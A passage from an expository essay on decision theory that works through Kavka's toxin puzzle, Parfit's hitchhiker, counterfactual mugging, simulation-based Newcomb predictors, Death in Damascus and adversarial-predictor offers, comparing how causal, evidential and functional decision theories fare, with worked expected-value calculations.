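The person would gladly be ill for a day in exchange for a million dollars, so the illness is not the obstacle. Kavka argues that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than an inner command that people can give themselves at will. The billionaire provides an excellent reason to *intend* to drink but no reason to *drink*, and people cannot intend whatever they like, just as they cannot believe whatever they like. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (Rudy-Hiller, 2019) notes that philosophers of action generally agree that the puzzle reveals some limit on forming intentions, but disagree about what the limit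 is.

Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, draws the parallel between Kavka's puzzle and Omega. In both cases a person can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. Followers of CDT who try to prepare by willpower alone may therefore be unable to form the intention that Omega would reward, because they know that once the boxes are in front of them they will see $1,000 to gain by taking both and nothing to lose. A contract avoids this difficulty by supplying a reason to one-box, and so does a certain kind of pride. Kavka allows that the puzzle would be easier for people who never release themselves from a promise to themselves, because they would lose something by breaking it.

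The philosopher David Gauthier offered a different solution. He argued that a person who has sincerely formed the intention to drink the toxin should choose the best act compatible with that commitment, which is to drink it. Someone who accepts this can expect to drink, and so can intend to. They become a millionaire and are ill for a day. Critics of this view have to explain why a rational person should be unable to collect the money. The difficulty for Gauthier is explaining why an intention should still count once it has secured the money and nobody will enforce it.

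### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert, faces the same difficulty with more at stake. The driver wants to rescue only someone who really will pay $1,000 in the city. Suppose the driver judges people correctly 99 per cent of the time and rescue is worth $1,000,000. Travellers who would pay average $989,010, and those who would not average $10,000. Being someone who would pay is better whenever the driver's accuracy is above about 50.025 per cent.

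Unlike many of Omega's choosers, the traveller can act before the driver decides. CDT therefore recommends a binding commitment, and a traveller who signs a $1,100 penalty for not paying, with a lawyer to enforce it, would be saved. Without the lawyer, a follower of CDT can offer only an intention to pay. They know that paying will achieve nothing once they have reached the city, so they cannot sincerely intend to do it, and the driver can tell. A follower of EDT has the same problem, because once in the city they learn nothing more about the rescue by paying.

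In real life most people would pay out of gratitude or because they had promised, and feeling ashamed could easily be worse for them than losing $1,000. We can remove these motives by replacing the driver with a mindless machine, and the payment with burning the money. Followers of FDT would still burn it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such people need no binding commitments, because they can adopt the best predisposition on the spot.

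Hardly anyone denies that a traveller stuck in the desert is better off being someone who will pay after being rescued. The disagreement is about whether the traveller should pay once they are at a cash machine in the city and nothing forces them to. Both sides argue as they do about someone who can see that both transparent boxes are full.

### Counterfactual mugging

Unlike the hitchhiker, who gets something for the $1,000, the chooser in Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) pays and gets nothing. Omega says it has just tossed a fair coin. On heads, it would have given the chooser $10,000, but only if it predicted that the chooser would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100. Omega is known to be honest and will never come back.

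Before the toss, a person who would pay on tails can expect

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a person who would refuse can expect nothing. If Omega's prediction is less than perfect, agreeing to pay is still better at any accuracy above 0.505. So anyone who hears of the game in advance should bind themselves to pay, and Nesov suggests a contract with a $1,000 penalty for refusing. But the chooser hears of the game only after the coin has landed. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in almost every quantum branch, so the chooser cannot take comfort in other selves who received the $10,000.

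Agents that use CDT or EDT refuse to pay. Paying would neither cause nor indicate anything good, because they already know that the coin landed tails. An agent that uses UDT pays, because it follows the plan that would have looked best before it learned anything.

One commenter argued for paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. Omega says it would have handed over $10,000, but it predicted that the chooser would have refused to pay on tails. The chooser would certainly wish to have been the sort of person who pays. The commenter concluded that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does something in a given situation had "better bloody well" do it when the situation arises.

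Another commenter offered a more everyday case. A lottery company comes to someone's house with the last two tickets, one of which will win $10,000. The householder is out, so a neighbour, Bob, buys one for them for $100 and picks the losing ticket. Most people would feel they owe Bob the $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Critics replied that repaying Bob also preserves a friendship and encourages him to do similar favours. The story also lacks the central feature of Omega's offer, because the prize doesn't depend on whether the householder would have repaid Bob.

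The simplest argument for refusing to pay Omega is that the coin has already landed, so the chance of getting $10,000 has gone from a half to zero, and paying $100 won't change that. The philosopher William MacAskill has defended the principle behind this argument, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: someone who knows for certain what each option pays should take the one that pays most. One-boxers don't break this principle when the box is opaque, because they don't know what is in it, but someone who pays Omega does, because they know that refusing would leave them $100 better off.

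A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anybody who would have refused Omega. Let p be the chance of meeting No-mega and 1 − p the chance of meeting Omega. A payer averages (1 − p) × $4,950 and a refuser p × $10,000, so it is better to be a payer only if p is below about 33 per cent. (The commenter who first worked this out got 31 per cent, by treating the payment as $1,000.)

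Defenders of paying answered that Omega is standing in front of the chooser and No-mega is not. But if the chooser may take into account that Omega has appeared, it is unclear why they may not also take into account that the coin landed tails. One reply was that the plan being judged covers only what to do when Omega asks, and that the remote chance of No-mega watching is cancelled by an equally remote chance of a being who rewards payers. That deals with No-mega, but it doesn't settle how much a chooser should pretend not to know. The question is harder if Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi, paying out if the digit is even and asking for money if it is odd. When Omega asks for money, the digit was always odd, and a chooser who could calculate faster would never have given the prize a 50 per cent chance.

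The advance calculation correctly shows that people who expect such offers should bind themselves to pay. But it gives someone who hasn't done so a reason to pay only if they already accept that the right act is the one the best plan requires, which causal decision theorists deny. Other commenters tested how far they would follow the plan by raising the stakes, until Omega was asking them to murder 15 people because humanity would have gained some enormous benefit if the coin had landed the other way. One reply was that anyone who seems to receive such an offer is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega.

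## What if Omega predicts you by simulating you?

Binding oneself to one box works only if Omega has not yet made its prediction. Aaronson and Neal argue that a chooser who is already looking at the boxes may still be in time to affect it. Suppose Omega predicts by running a detailed computer simulation of the chooser. The simulated chooser also sees two boxes, remembers the rules and wonders what to do. If the simulation is good enough, neither chooser can tell whether they are real or simulated. The simulated chooser's decision determines whether Omega puts the million in the real opaque box.

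### Why prediction might require a copy

Aaronson used to think that the whole problem was contradictory, but then found a way to take one box without believing that the future affects the past. It starts from an unusual definition, that "you" are anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. The argument then goes like this:

1. A decision can depend on anything, even a letter count from a summer-camp memory, so foreseeing it is as hard as foreseeing everything else about the person. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", by analogy with "complete" problems in computer science, whose solution would also solve every other problem in their class.
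2. A perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. In the same way, a perfect simulation of a person is that person.
3. The chooser therefore can't know whether they are made of flesh or running inside Omega. Pinching themselves won't help, because the simulated chooser does the same and also feels it.

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* states the second step more cautiously, saying that no test seems able to distinguish a perfect predictor of a person from a second copy of that person.

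Neal, who had the idea independently, doesn't rely on Aaronson's definition. A predictor can be moderately accurate by sorting people into groups, but Neal thinks that an accuracy of 0.9999 would require following one person's thoughts in detail. The choice might turn on whether a certain memory comes to mind, or whether a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. Neal also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how something works and not on what it is made of. A detailed enough simulation would then be conscious. (Whether anyone could scan a person that thoroughly is a separate question.)

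David Lewis suggested in 1979 that the best way to predict his choice would be to put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others proposed this without noticing that the chooser might be the replica.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post by a mathematics student, sets out the order of events:

1. Omega scans the real chooser and starts the simulation.
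2. Omega tells the simulated chooser that it has already made its prediction, which is false.
3. The simulated chooser decides, and Omega bases its prediction on that decision.
4. Omega shows the real chooser the boxes.
5. The real chooser decides.

A commenter objected that a theory that lets choices affect earlier events is no longer CDT. But the simulated choice comes before the prediction, and the real choice affects nothing earlier. The only unusual feature is that the chooser doesn't know which of the two choices they are making, and CDT can handle that kind of uncertainty. One reply compared it to knowing you are descended from a famous person but not whether you are their grandchild or great-grandchild.

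### Why CDT now recommends one box

Assume for now that the simulated chooser wants the real one to have as much money as possible. The effects of each choice are:

| | If the chooser is real | If the chooser is the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | The real person gets what is in the opaque box | Omega puts $1,000,000 in the real opaque box |
| Two-boxing | The real person gets the same and another $1,000 | Omega leaves the real opaque box empty |
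| Advantage of one-boxing | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing is no longer better in every state, so the dominance argument fails. Let c be the chance that the chooser is the simulation. In dollars, the expected advantage of one-boxing under CDT is

c × 1,000,000 − (1 − c) × 1,000

At even odds this is $500,000 − $500, or $499,500. One-boxing is better whenever c is greater than 1,000/1,001,000, or 1 in 1,001.

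EDT also recommends taking one box. Neal calculates its margin as $999,000 × R, about twice CDT's figure when Omega is very accurate. EDT's figure is larger because it includes the choice's value as favorable evidence about what the other chooser does, while CDT counts only the choice's effects. But $999,000 is the total for both choosers if each adds $499,500 on average by one-boxing.

The argument also changes the advice of the friend who has looked into the opaque box. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, points out that the friend may not be there if the chooser is a simulation. A friend who is there and understands the situation will advise taking one box, since the friend might be part of the simulation too.

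### How likely is it that the chooser is the simulation?

With one real chooser and one simulated chooser, even odds seem natural. The odds are less clear when the number of copies depends on chance. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an experimenter tosses a fair coin while a person is unconscious. On heads, she makes a thousand copies of the person and wakes each one in an identical white room. On tails, she makes no copies, and the person wakes in a white room. Many people who wake in a white room would say the odds of heads are still even. But suppose that on heads she paints 999 of the thousand rooms blue. Anyone who gave even odds before would now have to conclude, on waking in a white room, that the coin almost certainly landed tails. Many people find that just as hard to accept as odds of 1,000 to 1 on heads in the original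 case.

The same disagreement arises when Omega simulates the chooser. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. It tosses a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails it simulates the chooser and fills the box to match. "Halfers" say the chooser faces the boxes whichever way the coin lands, so the chance of tails is still one half and the chance of being the simulation is one quarter. "Thirders" say tails produces two choosers and heads only one, so the chance of being the simulation is one third. One-boxing is better by $249,250 for halfers and about $332,667 for thirders.

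Halfers and thirders also need different levels of accuracy from Omega before they one-box. Suppose Omega simulates the chooser with probability m and otherwise fills the box at random. Halfers put the chance of being the simulation at m/2, and thirders put it at m/(1 + m). A thirder who follows CDT should one-box if m is above 1 in 1,000, which means Omega's accuracy is above 0.5005. This is the same threshold as for EDT. A halfer who follows CDT needs an accuracy of about 0.501.

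Thirders match EDT here because of a result by Piccione and Rubinstein. If a problem depends on exact copies of the chooser, the best plan made in advance is always one of the plans that CDT allows a thirder. Cooper and colleagues extend this to many cases without literal copies, but their methods require the predictor's response to change continuously with the chooser's probabilities. The response of an Omega that bets on the likelier act instead changes abruptly when the probability of an act passes one half, so their methods don't cover it.

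### Several unreliable simulations

Neal also considers an Omega that can't simulate people perfectly, so it runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice. Neal ignores cases where a simulated chooser gets distracted and reasons differently, and looks only at choosers who deliberately randomize. The real chooser and the three simulated ones each independently two-box with probability q.

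Omega leaves the box empty if at least two of the simulated choosers take both boxes, which has a probability of 3q² − 2q³. The average payoff in dollars is therefore

(1 − 3q² + 2q³) × 1,000,000 + 1,000q

This is highest when q(1 − q) = 1/6,000, so the chooser should two-box about once in 6,000 times. The average is then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than from always one-boxing.

The gain is much smaller than in the ordinary coin trick because this Omega doesn't know q. An Omega that knows q and bets on the likelier act always fills the box if q is below one half. An Omega with three simulations has to judge from three results, and two unlucky ones lose the million. With a single simulation, one unlucky result is enough, so randomizing never pays. More simulations give Omega a better idea of which act is likelier, which makes randomizing more profitable:

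| How Omega predicts | Average with two coins (q = 0.25) | Best value of q | Largest gain over one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulation | $750,250 | 0 | None |
| Majority of three simulations | $844,000 | About 1 in 6,000 | 8 cents |
| Majority of five simulations | $896,734 | About 1 in 172 | $3.87 |
| The likelier act | $1,000,250 | Just below 0.5 | Almost $500 |

The choosers also have a reason to randomize. Each has a one in four chance of being real, in which case one-boxing costs $1,000. If they are simulated, their choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which has a probability of 2q(1 − q). The expected gain and loss from one-boxing are equal when q(1 − q) = 1/6,000, as before. If all the others are certain to one-box, a simulated chooser can't change the majority, so two-boxing looks better by an expected $250. Neal concludes that it is wrong to think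 of the real and simulated choosers as one person who must make the same choice.

CDT doesn't guarantee this good result. If all the others are certain to two-box, nobody in a simulation can change the majority either, so two-boxing again looks better by $250. A group of causal decision theorists who expect one another to two-box will do so, and the real one will get $1,000.

### Can the chooser find out which one they are?

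If the chooser could tell whether they were in the simulation, they could take one box there and both boxes in reality. Omega would predict one-boxing and fill the opaque box, and the real chooser would leave with $1,001,000.

A reader of Aaronson's blog suggested a way to do this without any sign of whether they were the simulation. They would assume they were and take one box, so that their real self could take both, but they added, "Wait, something's not right". Aaronson answered that the real self would make the same assumption and also take one box, though it would contain $1,000,000.

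Even strong evidence of being real might not justify taking both boxes. Suppose the chooser takes both boxes if something convinces them that they are real, and otherwise takes one. If the real chooser is convinced, they gain another $1,000, but if the simulated chooser is convinced, the real one loses $1,000,000. So even if the real chooser is always convinced, this strategy gains money on average only if the simulated chooser is convinced less than once in 1,000 times.

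To prevent the trick, Omega must copy much more than a brain. Neal's predictor needs detailed knowledge of the chooser's body and of everything in the examination room and the room with the boxes, perhaps including how coins will land. It must also finish the simulation before the real chooser starts to deliberate, either by running it faster than real life or by slowing time for the real chooser, for example with a strong gravitational field. Any clock in the simulated room must show the time when the real chooser will be there.

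Omega can simulate a quantum coin convincingly without being able to foresee how the real one will land. Heads is equally likely in the simulation and in reality, so a chooser who sees heads learns nothing about which one they are in. If the two coins land differently, Omega's prediction may be wrong, but neither chooser can detect the mismatch because neither sees both coins.

News from outside is a bigger problem, so Neal requires the rooms to be cut off from the rest of the world. Suppose a friend outside could send the chooser the solution to a code that the chooser can check but not break. A simulated friend could do this only if Omega had examined the real friend or broken the code, so a correct solution would be evidence that the chooser was real. One of Aaronson's readers noted that people may also act on friends' advice, so Omega might have to simulate everyone around the chooser.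 A commenter on *newcomb variant* proposed letting the result of a baseball game decide whether to open a box. Another replied that this would work only if Omega was willing to simulate the game.

The chooser could also look for clues by working out what motive Omega would have to simulate somebody. A commenter on the same post thought this might work, but pointed out that Omega would have a reason to tamper with that part of the simulated chooser's reasoning so that they concluded they were real. The simulation would no longer be faithful, but it could still show Omega what the person does when convinced of being real.

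*newcomb variant* describes a puzzle in which the chooser may be able to infer that they are in a simulation. They open one of two boxes and find $100. Omega puts $100 in each box if it predicts that someone who finds $100 in the first will leave the second shut, and otherwise leaves both empty. If Omega never errs, a chooser who is going to open the second box can infer that the real boxes are empty and that they themselves must be in a simulation. But if they therefore decide to leave it shut, the real boxes will contain $100 each, and they can no longer infer from the $100 whether they are in a simulation.

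### Does Omega need a conscious copy?

The first commenter on Aaronson's post doubted that Omega needs to simulate the whole person, since it only has to predict which boxes they take. Aaronson answered that the choice could depend on any feeling or childhood memory. Another reader replied that people have limited mental powers and can't really base a decision on just anything. Aaronson then narrowed his claim, saying that Omega must predict the choice and anything that might affect it, and that the simulated copy has to exist only at the moment of choosing.

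The narrower claim is easier to accept, but it doesn't show that Omega needs a conscious copy of everyone. A choice can depend on a memory of summer camp, but most people's choices probably don't. If a professor has defended two-boxing for thirty years, Omega can make a good prediction from their list of publications. The first commenter later joked that if Aaronson's solution became famous, Omega would only have to check whether people knew and accepted it. Omega would then predict one-boxing for nearly everybody, and two-boxing would be the best choice.

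Omega might also predict a decision without simulating the detailed thoughts that lead to it, as a commenter on *newcomb variant* argued. Similarly, anyone can tell that the product of two long numbers ending in 5 also ends in 5 without doing the multiplication.

Cooper and colleagues suggest a way to keep the argument even if Omega doesn't simulate anyone. If the prediction is sure to match the chooser's act, perhaps the chooser should treat it as an exact copy of themselves and allow that they might be that copy. This is difficult to accept when the prediction is just a tick on a form, because a tick can't think, so a chooser who is thinking can't be one.

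A better reply is that the chooser doesn't have to be sure how Omega works. If they think there is a 1 per cent chance that it uses a conscious simulation, one-boxing is better under CDT by about $4,000 for halfers and $9,000 for thirders. Neal assumes that the chooser knows the method, and recommends two-boxing against a predictor that only sorts people into groups. This advice is safe only for a chooser who is nearly certain that Omega isn't simulating them.

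### Would a simulation care about the money?

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* admits that the argument may fail because a simulated chooser might not care what the real one receives. Omega will presumably end the simulation soon after the choice, whichever boxes the simulated chooser takes. Neal agrees that someone who cares only about themselves should choose as if they were real. CDT would then recommend two boxes again, and EDT would still recommend one.

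Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since the two choosers have almost identical thoughts and neither knows which one they are. People also change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in this narrow sense would have no reason to care about their own future. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because most people expect to become their future selves, whereas the simulated chooser won't become the real one.

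The argument requires only slight sympathy for the real person, though. At even odds of being the simulation, one-boxing is better as long as a simulated chooser would value each dollar the real person gets at more than a tenth of a cent. No sympathy is needed if, as Neal's 2006 paper suggests, the chooser always meant to give the money to charity, because the simulated and real choosers then both want the charity to get as much as possible.

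### What if Omega's models have no experiences?

If Omega's models have no experiences, as LessWrong's conventions require, the chooser knows that they aren't one of the models, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. A functionalist can reply that a sufficiently detailed model must have experiences. Functionalists don't believe that there can be zombies, which is what philosophers call things that behave exactly like conscious people but have no experiences. Neal accepts that if Omega did use a zombie, the chooser should treat Omega like a predictor that sorts people into groups, and take both boxes.

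If simulations had no experiences, having experiences would prove that the chooser was real, but the chooser still couldn't use this to win $1,001,000. An accurate simulation of someone who reasons "I am conscious, so I am real, so I will take both boxes" would go through the same steps, even though it would be wrong about being conscious. Omega would see it take both boxes and leave the real opaque box empty.

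### Is it still Newcomb's problem?

The chooser is supposed to know that Omega has already filled the boxes. A chooser who might be a simulation doesn't know this, and if they are a simulation, Omega has lied to them. Omega could stay honest by saying that either it has filled the boxes or it is now simulating the chooser, but this would tell the chooser about the loophole.

A reader of Aaronson's blog suggested that perhaps the chooser should stop believing that the boxes' contents are fixed, since whoever runs a simulation can always wait for the choice before deciding what the simulated boxes contain. Aaronson replied that the aim is still to earn as much as possible for the person in the real world, where the boxes obey ordinary physical laws.

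Neal accepts that the simulation story may break the rules of Newcomb's problem, but holds that if it does, the problem with near-perfect prediction is impossible. If the story is allowed, both EDT and CDT recommend one box, so the case can't show which theory is right. Either way, Neal argues, the strong appeal of one-boxing when R is close to 1 is no evidence for EDT. The most doubtful step in this argument is the claim that only a conscious simulation could predict so accurately. The argument also doesn't resolve the dispute for less accurate predictors. At R = 0.9, Omega may not need a simulation, and one-boxers still expect $900,000.

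## What works against a predictor that wants you to lose?

In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer wants Omega to be right, because Omega pays $1,000,000 to people who predictably take only one box. Even people who try to outwit Omega hope it will mistake them for one-boxers. Other imagined predictors gain from every correct prediction, so being predictable to them is never safe. Tossing a coin adds less than $500 to a one-boxer's million at best, but against a hostile predictor it can mean losing half the time instead of nearly every time.

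### Matching pennies

The simplest hostile game is matching pennies. Two players each put down a penny, heads or tails up, and reveal them together. One player, the matcher, wins $1 from the other, the chooser, if the pennies match and pays the chooser $1 if they differ. Suppose the matcher is a predictor that foresees deliberate choices with accuracy R. The chooser then averages (1 − R) − R, or 1 − 2R, dollars a round. At R = 0.99, the chooser loses 98 cents a round on average, whether they choose heads or tails.

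Tossing a fair coin stops the losses. If the predictor shows heads with probability h and can't foresee the toss, the pennies match with probability h × ½ + (1 − h) × ½, which is ½ for any h. The coin must be fair, because a predictor that knows a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time will always show heads and win an average of 20 cents a round.

Choosing by coin flip limits the predictor to being right half the time, but can't reduce its accuracy further. To win more than half the time, the chooser would have to foresee the predictor's move, as Scriven's contrarian does. The chooser also needs a real coin, because people are bad at acting randomly. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

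### Death in Damascus

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought the best-known hostile predictor into decision theory in 1978. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, tells the story about a woman named Tereza. Death works from an appointment book that lists a time and a place for each person, and people die only if they are there. Tereza bumps into Death in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death is a reliable predictor of where she will be. Khan values survival at 10 and puts the cost of fleeing at 1:

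| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Tereza stays in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Tereza flees to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Let d be the probability that Death will be in Damascus. CDT values staying at 10 × (1 − d) and fleeing at 10 × d − 1, so fleeing is better if d is above 0.55. If Death is right 99 per cent of the time, Tereza's deliberation goes round in a circle:

1. She leans towards staying. Death has probably foreseen this, so d is close to 0.99. Staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing 8.9.
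2. She decides to flee. Death has probably foreseen that too, so d falls to about 0.01. Staying is now worth 9.9 and fleeing −0.9.
3. She decides to stay after all, which takes her back to the first step.

CDT has no such trouble with Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the chooser believes about the opaque box.

A follower of EDT stays in Damascus. Tereza has only a 1 per cent chance of living in either city, so staying just saves her the journey. Its evidential value is 0.1, compared with −0.9 for fleeing. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death is infallible and the journey costs $1,000, and they call the correct decision "rather obvious". They object, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that CDT treats the current decision as the one thing the predictor can't foresee. A causal decision theorist can again reply that the prediction is already fixed, but that doesn't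 help Tereza work out which city is safe.

### Can CDT settle on a mixture?

Causal decision theorists disagree about where Tereza's deliberation should end. Gibbard and Harper thought CDT was right to leave her unsettled, since whichever city she chose, she would then prefer the other. Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius instead let her settle on a mixture, which means fleeing with some fixed probability. The right mixture makes the two cities look equally good, which here requires d to be 0.55. If Death is 99 per cent accurate, d reaches 0.55 when Tereza's probability of fleeing is about 0.45. (Khan gives 0.474, which doesn't fit the payoffs in the table.) In Joyce's version, she can carry out the mixture if she has a chance device. In a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, only the two definite acts are available, so her deliberation stops at a point of balance and she remains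 undecided.

The figure of 0.45 assumes that Death is still 99 per cent accurate about where she ends up. In that case the mixture doesn't save her, because Death foresees the device's result. If Death knows only the device's odds, he will wait in Damascus, the likelier city, and the mixture is worth about 4. A fair coin is better, because it gives her an even chance of survival and a value of 4.5 whichever city Death picks.

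Khan also examines whether EDT with the tickle defence would reach the same mixture. This version of EDT two-boxes in Newcomb's problem however one fills in the details, but whether it reaches the mixture in Death in Damascus depends on exactly how people's beliefs about where Death is change as they learn their own inclinations. The tickle defence therefore can't be relied on to make EDT and CDT agree when the predictor is hostile.

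### Paying for a coin toss

Ahmed added a coin to the story in 2014. A merchant offers, for a small fee, to decide the chooser's destination with a fair coin that Death cannot foresee. Suppose survival is worth 10 and fleeing no longer carries a penalty. With R = 0.99, the expected value under EDT is 0.1 for either city and 5 minus the fee for the coin, so someone who follows EDT pays the merchant.

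Lu uses Ahmed's table of payoffs in *On Dicing with Death* to show that CDT never recommends paying for the coin. Staying is worth 10 × (1 − d) and fleeing is worth 10 × d. These values add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The coin is worth 5 minus the fee, which is always less than the better of the two. Ahmed regards this as a decisive counterexample to CDT.

Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, model a version without a fee. They developed a mathematical notation for EDT and wrote a program that applies it to several puzzles. In this one, a merchant values survival at 1,000 and loses 1 by travelling. The merchant can stay, flee or consult a "random oracle", a fair coin that even Death can't predict. Death knows which strategy the merchant uses, and tosses his own coin if the merchant randomizes. EDT recommends the oracle.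 Di Lavore and Román report its expected value as 445.5, but the four equally likely payoffs in their table (0, 999, 1,000 and −1) average 499.5. This is 500 for a half chance of surviving, minus 0.5 for a half chance of travelling.

Schwarz's blog post *Dicing with death* defends CDT against Ahmed by looking at how an undecided person ends up in one city or the other. Deliberation can't settle the matter, so something else must break the tie, such as a chance event in the brain. In Harper's phrase, this person has "reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". The comparison with EDT then depends on what Death can foresee:

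| What Death can foresee | Average for an undecided follower of CDT | Average for a follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's story is the third row. Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision there, because an undecided person who knows that Death can foresee the tie-break expects to die, so either city looks better than staying undecided. Paying to toss the coin isn't stable either. Someone sure they will toss it can reason that Death's location no longer depends on a prediction of where they will go, so riding straight to Aleppo offers the same even chance of survival without the fee. Schwarz concludes that CDT may have no stable answer here, though deciding to toss the coin is the best of the unstable ones.

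To make the argument more vivid, Schwarz supposes that the merchant demands the chooser's arms in exchange for the toss. Death foresees decisions, even a last-moment one to give in to temptation, skip the toss and ride to Aleppo with both arms. Travellers who talk themselves out of the exchange will usually find him waiting, while half of those who give up their arms will live.

Lu also defends CDT, arguing that the story needs to explain how Death can foresee every decision but not a coin toss, and that tossing the coin looks less attractive once the story explains this. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares recommend FDT because they think Ahmed's case shows that CDT has too narrow a view of what depends on a choice.

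### The adversarial offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a hostile predictor whose customers can decline to buy, unlike Death's victims, who must go somewhere. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

A follower of CDT works out the value of the boxes like this:

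1. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the seller predicted the first or the second box, and p₀ the probability that she predicted no purchase. They add up to 1.
2. The first box contains $3 with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁.
3. Those two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more.
4. One of the boxes is therefore worth at least $1.50, which is at least 50 cents more than it costs. The follower of CDT buys it.

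But whichever box the buyer chooses, it contains $3 only if the seller predicted wrongly, which happens a quarter of the time. The box is therefore worth 75 cents on average, and a buyer who pays $1 for it loses 25 cents on average. A follower of EDT expects this loss and buys nothing, while a follower of CDT recognizes it only after paying.

The seller doesn't need to be that accurate. If she is right 51 per cent of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. A follower of CDT then values one of them at $1.01 or more, while buyers get back an average of about 99 cents for each dollar they pay. A follower of CDT must be completely unpredictable to be safe from every such offer.

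Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction but before showing the boxes, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. At that point, a follower of CDT predicts Tuesday's purchase as they would any other event and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so they pay the 20 cents. They could have kept their money by refusing both offers. CDT's advice changes between Monday and Tuesday even though the seller has already made her prediction. In Newcomb's problem, the advice changes only once Omega has examined the chooser.

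Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* describes a related case in which a follower of CDT turns down free money. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000, and a brain scan has already determined which box the chooser will end up with. The chooser can take a box now, or accept $1,000 and choose between the boxes in five minutes. The follower of CDT takes a box now and ends up $1,000 poorer than if they had waited.

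### How causal decision theorists reply to the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several defences of CDT. One is that nobody could predict a true follower of CDT well enough to make the offer. This is hard to maintain for a program that uses no randomness, because a seller with a copy of its code can predict it perfectly. Another is that CDT isn't meant for such situations, so testing it on them is like testing a car underwater. But the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal decision theorists regard as a showcase for their theory.

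Jeffrey's idea of choosing only ratifiable acts doesn't help, because none of the three options is ratifiable. Someone who has settled on buying one box expects the money to be in the other, and someone who has settled on buying nothing expects to find $3 in both.

A follower of CDT could also stick to whatever plan they would have bound themselves to before the first decision. This prevents the certain loss, since buying nothing on either day is better than paying to cancel, but it doesn't prevent the average loss when there is only one decision. It also lets a trivial choice change a later decision. Suppose somebody decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, Omega examines them on Friday, and they face Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. Under this rule they would one-box, because their first decision came before the examination, but they would two-box if they hadn't had the peppermint decision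 to make.

The most promising repair that Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss lets the buyer consider several sets of probabilities, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. The buyer then judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. Neither box is worth $1 by that standard, so the buyer buys neither. The same person still takes both of Newcomb's boxes, because two-boxing is $1,000 better on every set of probabilities. The drawback is that the buyer refuses both $1 boxes despite believing that at least one must be a good buy.

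In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends buying a box. On Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, an act must still look best at the moment of choosing, after the chooser considers what the choice indicates about the seller's prediction. No option passes this test, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than an EDT follower. If the seller can foresee it, CDT has no stable advice, and Schwarz thinks refusing to buy is still better than buying.

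A fair coin that the seller can't foresee has the same effect as Schwarz's indecision. If she fills one box and the buyer tosses the coin to pick a box, the buyer finds $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. But CDT doesn't require the toss. Its followers could instead break a tie between the boxes by alphabetical order, which the seller could easily foresee. An extra cent in one box might also stop them from tossing.

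The seller can answer by leaving both boxes empty for anyone she expects to toss a coin, much as Nozick's Being punishes choosers who randomize. The buyer then loses the dollar. If s is the chance that she does this, a coin-tosser gains 0.5 − 1.5s dollars on average, so the toss is profitable if s is below one third. In Newcomb's problem, a 1 in 4,000 chance of punishment was enough to spoil the two-coin trick. The coin is therefore far more useful here, but a buyer who thinks the seller is likely to punish it should keep the dollar.

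### Newcomb insurance

In a 2014 book, Ahmed combined a prediction that rewards one-boxing with a bet on the predictor. The transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing, and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, the chooser must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The chooser knows that the predictor's accuracy is above 75 per cent. The total payoffs are:

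| Plan | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
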